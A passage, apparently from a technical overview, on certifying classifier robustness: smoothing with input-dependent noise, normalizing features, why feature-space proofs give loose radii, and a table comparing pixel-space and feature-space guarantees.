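Súkeník and colleagues calculated that, for $p_A = 0.999$, certification is impossible if the attacked input's noise level $\sigma$ is below 90.8% of the original's on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 or 99.4% on ImageNet. They then derived valid certificates for a $\sigma$ that changes by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, these improved on constant noise when $\sigma$ was 0.12 or 0.25, but were generally worse at 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes another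 valid scheme, which also limits how fast the noise may vary.

The same restriction would apply to smoothing features with noise proportional to $\lVert X\rVert_F$, because a relative attack can shrink the features by a fraction $\lambda$, and the noise would shrink with them. For the 384,000 speech features of a ten-second recording, no certificate is possible at $p_A = 0.999$ under Súkeník and colleagues' formula once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.4%.

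Scaling the feature vector to length 1 before adding the noise avoids the problem. A relative attack with $\lambda = 0.5$ can turn the feature vector by at most 30 degrees, which moves the scaled vector by at most 0.52. Noise of constant size can then certify the label, but the head can no longer use the feature vector's original length.

### Proofs that include unreachable features

A proof over a feature ball holds for real inputs even if many points in the ball are unreachable, but the radius it gives may be needlessly small. In the toy classifier from the beginning, the features were $(3x_1, 4x_1)$ and the score was $2u_1 - u_2 - 1$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the score is 1, and the head's label cannot change up to a feature distance of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. The encoder stretches distances by up to 5, so the proof guarantees the label up to a pixel distance of 0.09.

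The true distance is 0.5. The feature-space proof allows for movement in the direction $(-2, 1)$, which lowers the score fastest, although changing the input moves the features only along $(3, 4)$. Treating the encoder and head as one function avoids this looseness. The score is then $2x_1 - 1$, and dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives exactly 0.5.

For a deep network, excluding some of the unreachable features is more practical. AlexNet's normalized features are never negative and have a fixed length at each position. Voráček and Hein added these constraints and greatly enlarged their certified radii, even though the remaining set still contained many features that no image produces. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ball with a set built from the embeddings of five paraphrases. With this set, they found differences between two attention heads that they could not distinguish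 using the small ball.

None of this is a defect if the attacker can modify the features directly, because they can then reach every point in the ball.

| | Pixel-space bound | Direct feature perturbation | Feature-distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label stays fixed for | every image in the pixel ball | every vector added to the features | every image with nearby features |
| Methods | smoothing, margin over Lipschitz constant | margin of a linear head, set propagation | prototypes in LPIPS space |
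| Same radius on two models | same threat | usually different threats | same threat only with a shared $\varphi$ |
| Not covered | similar-looking images outside the ball | inputs that move the features further | similar-looking images with distant features |
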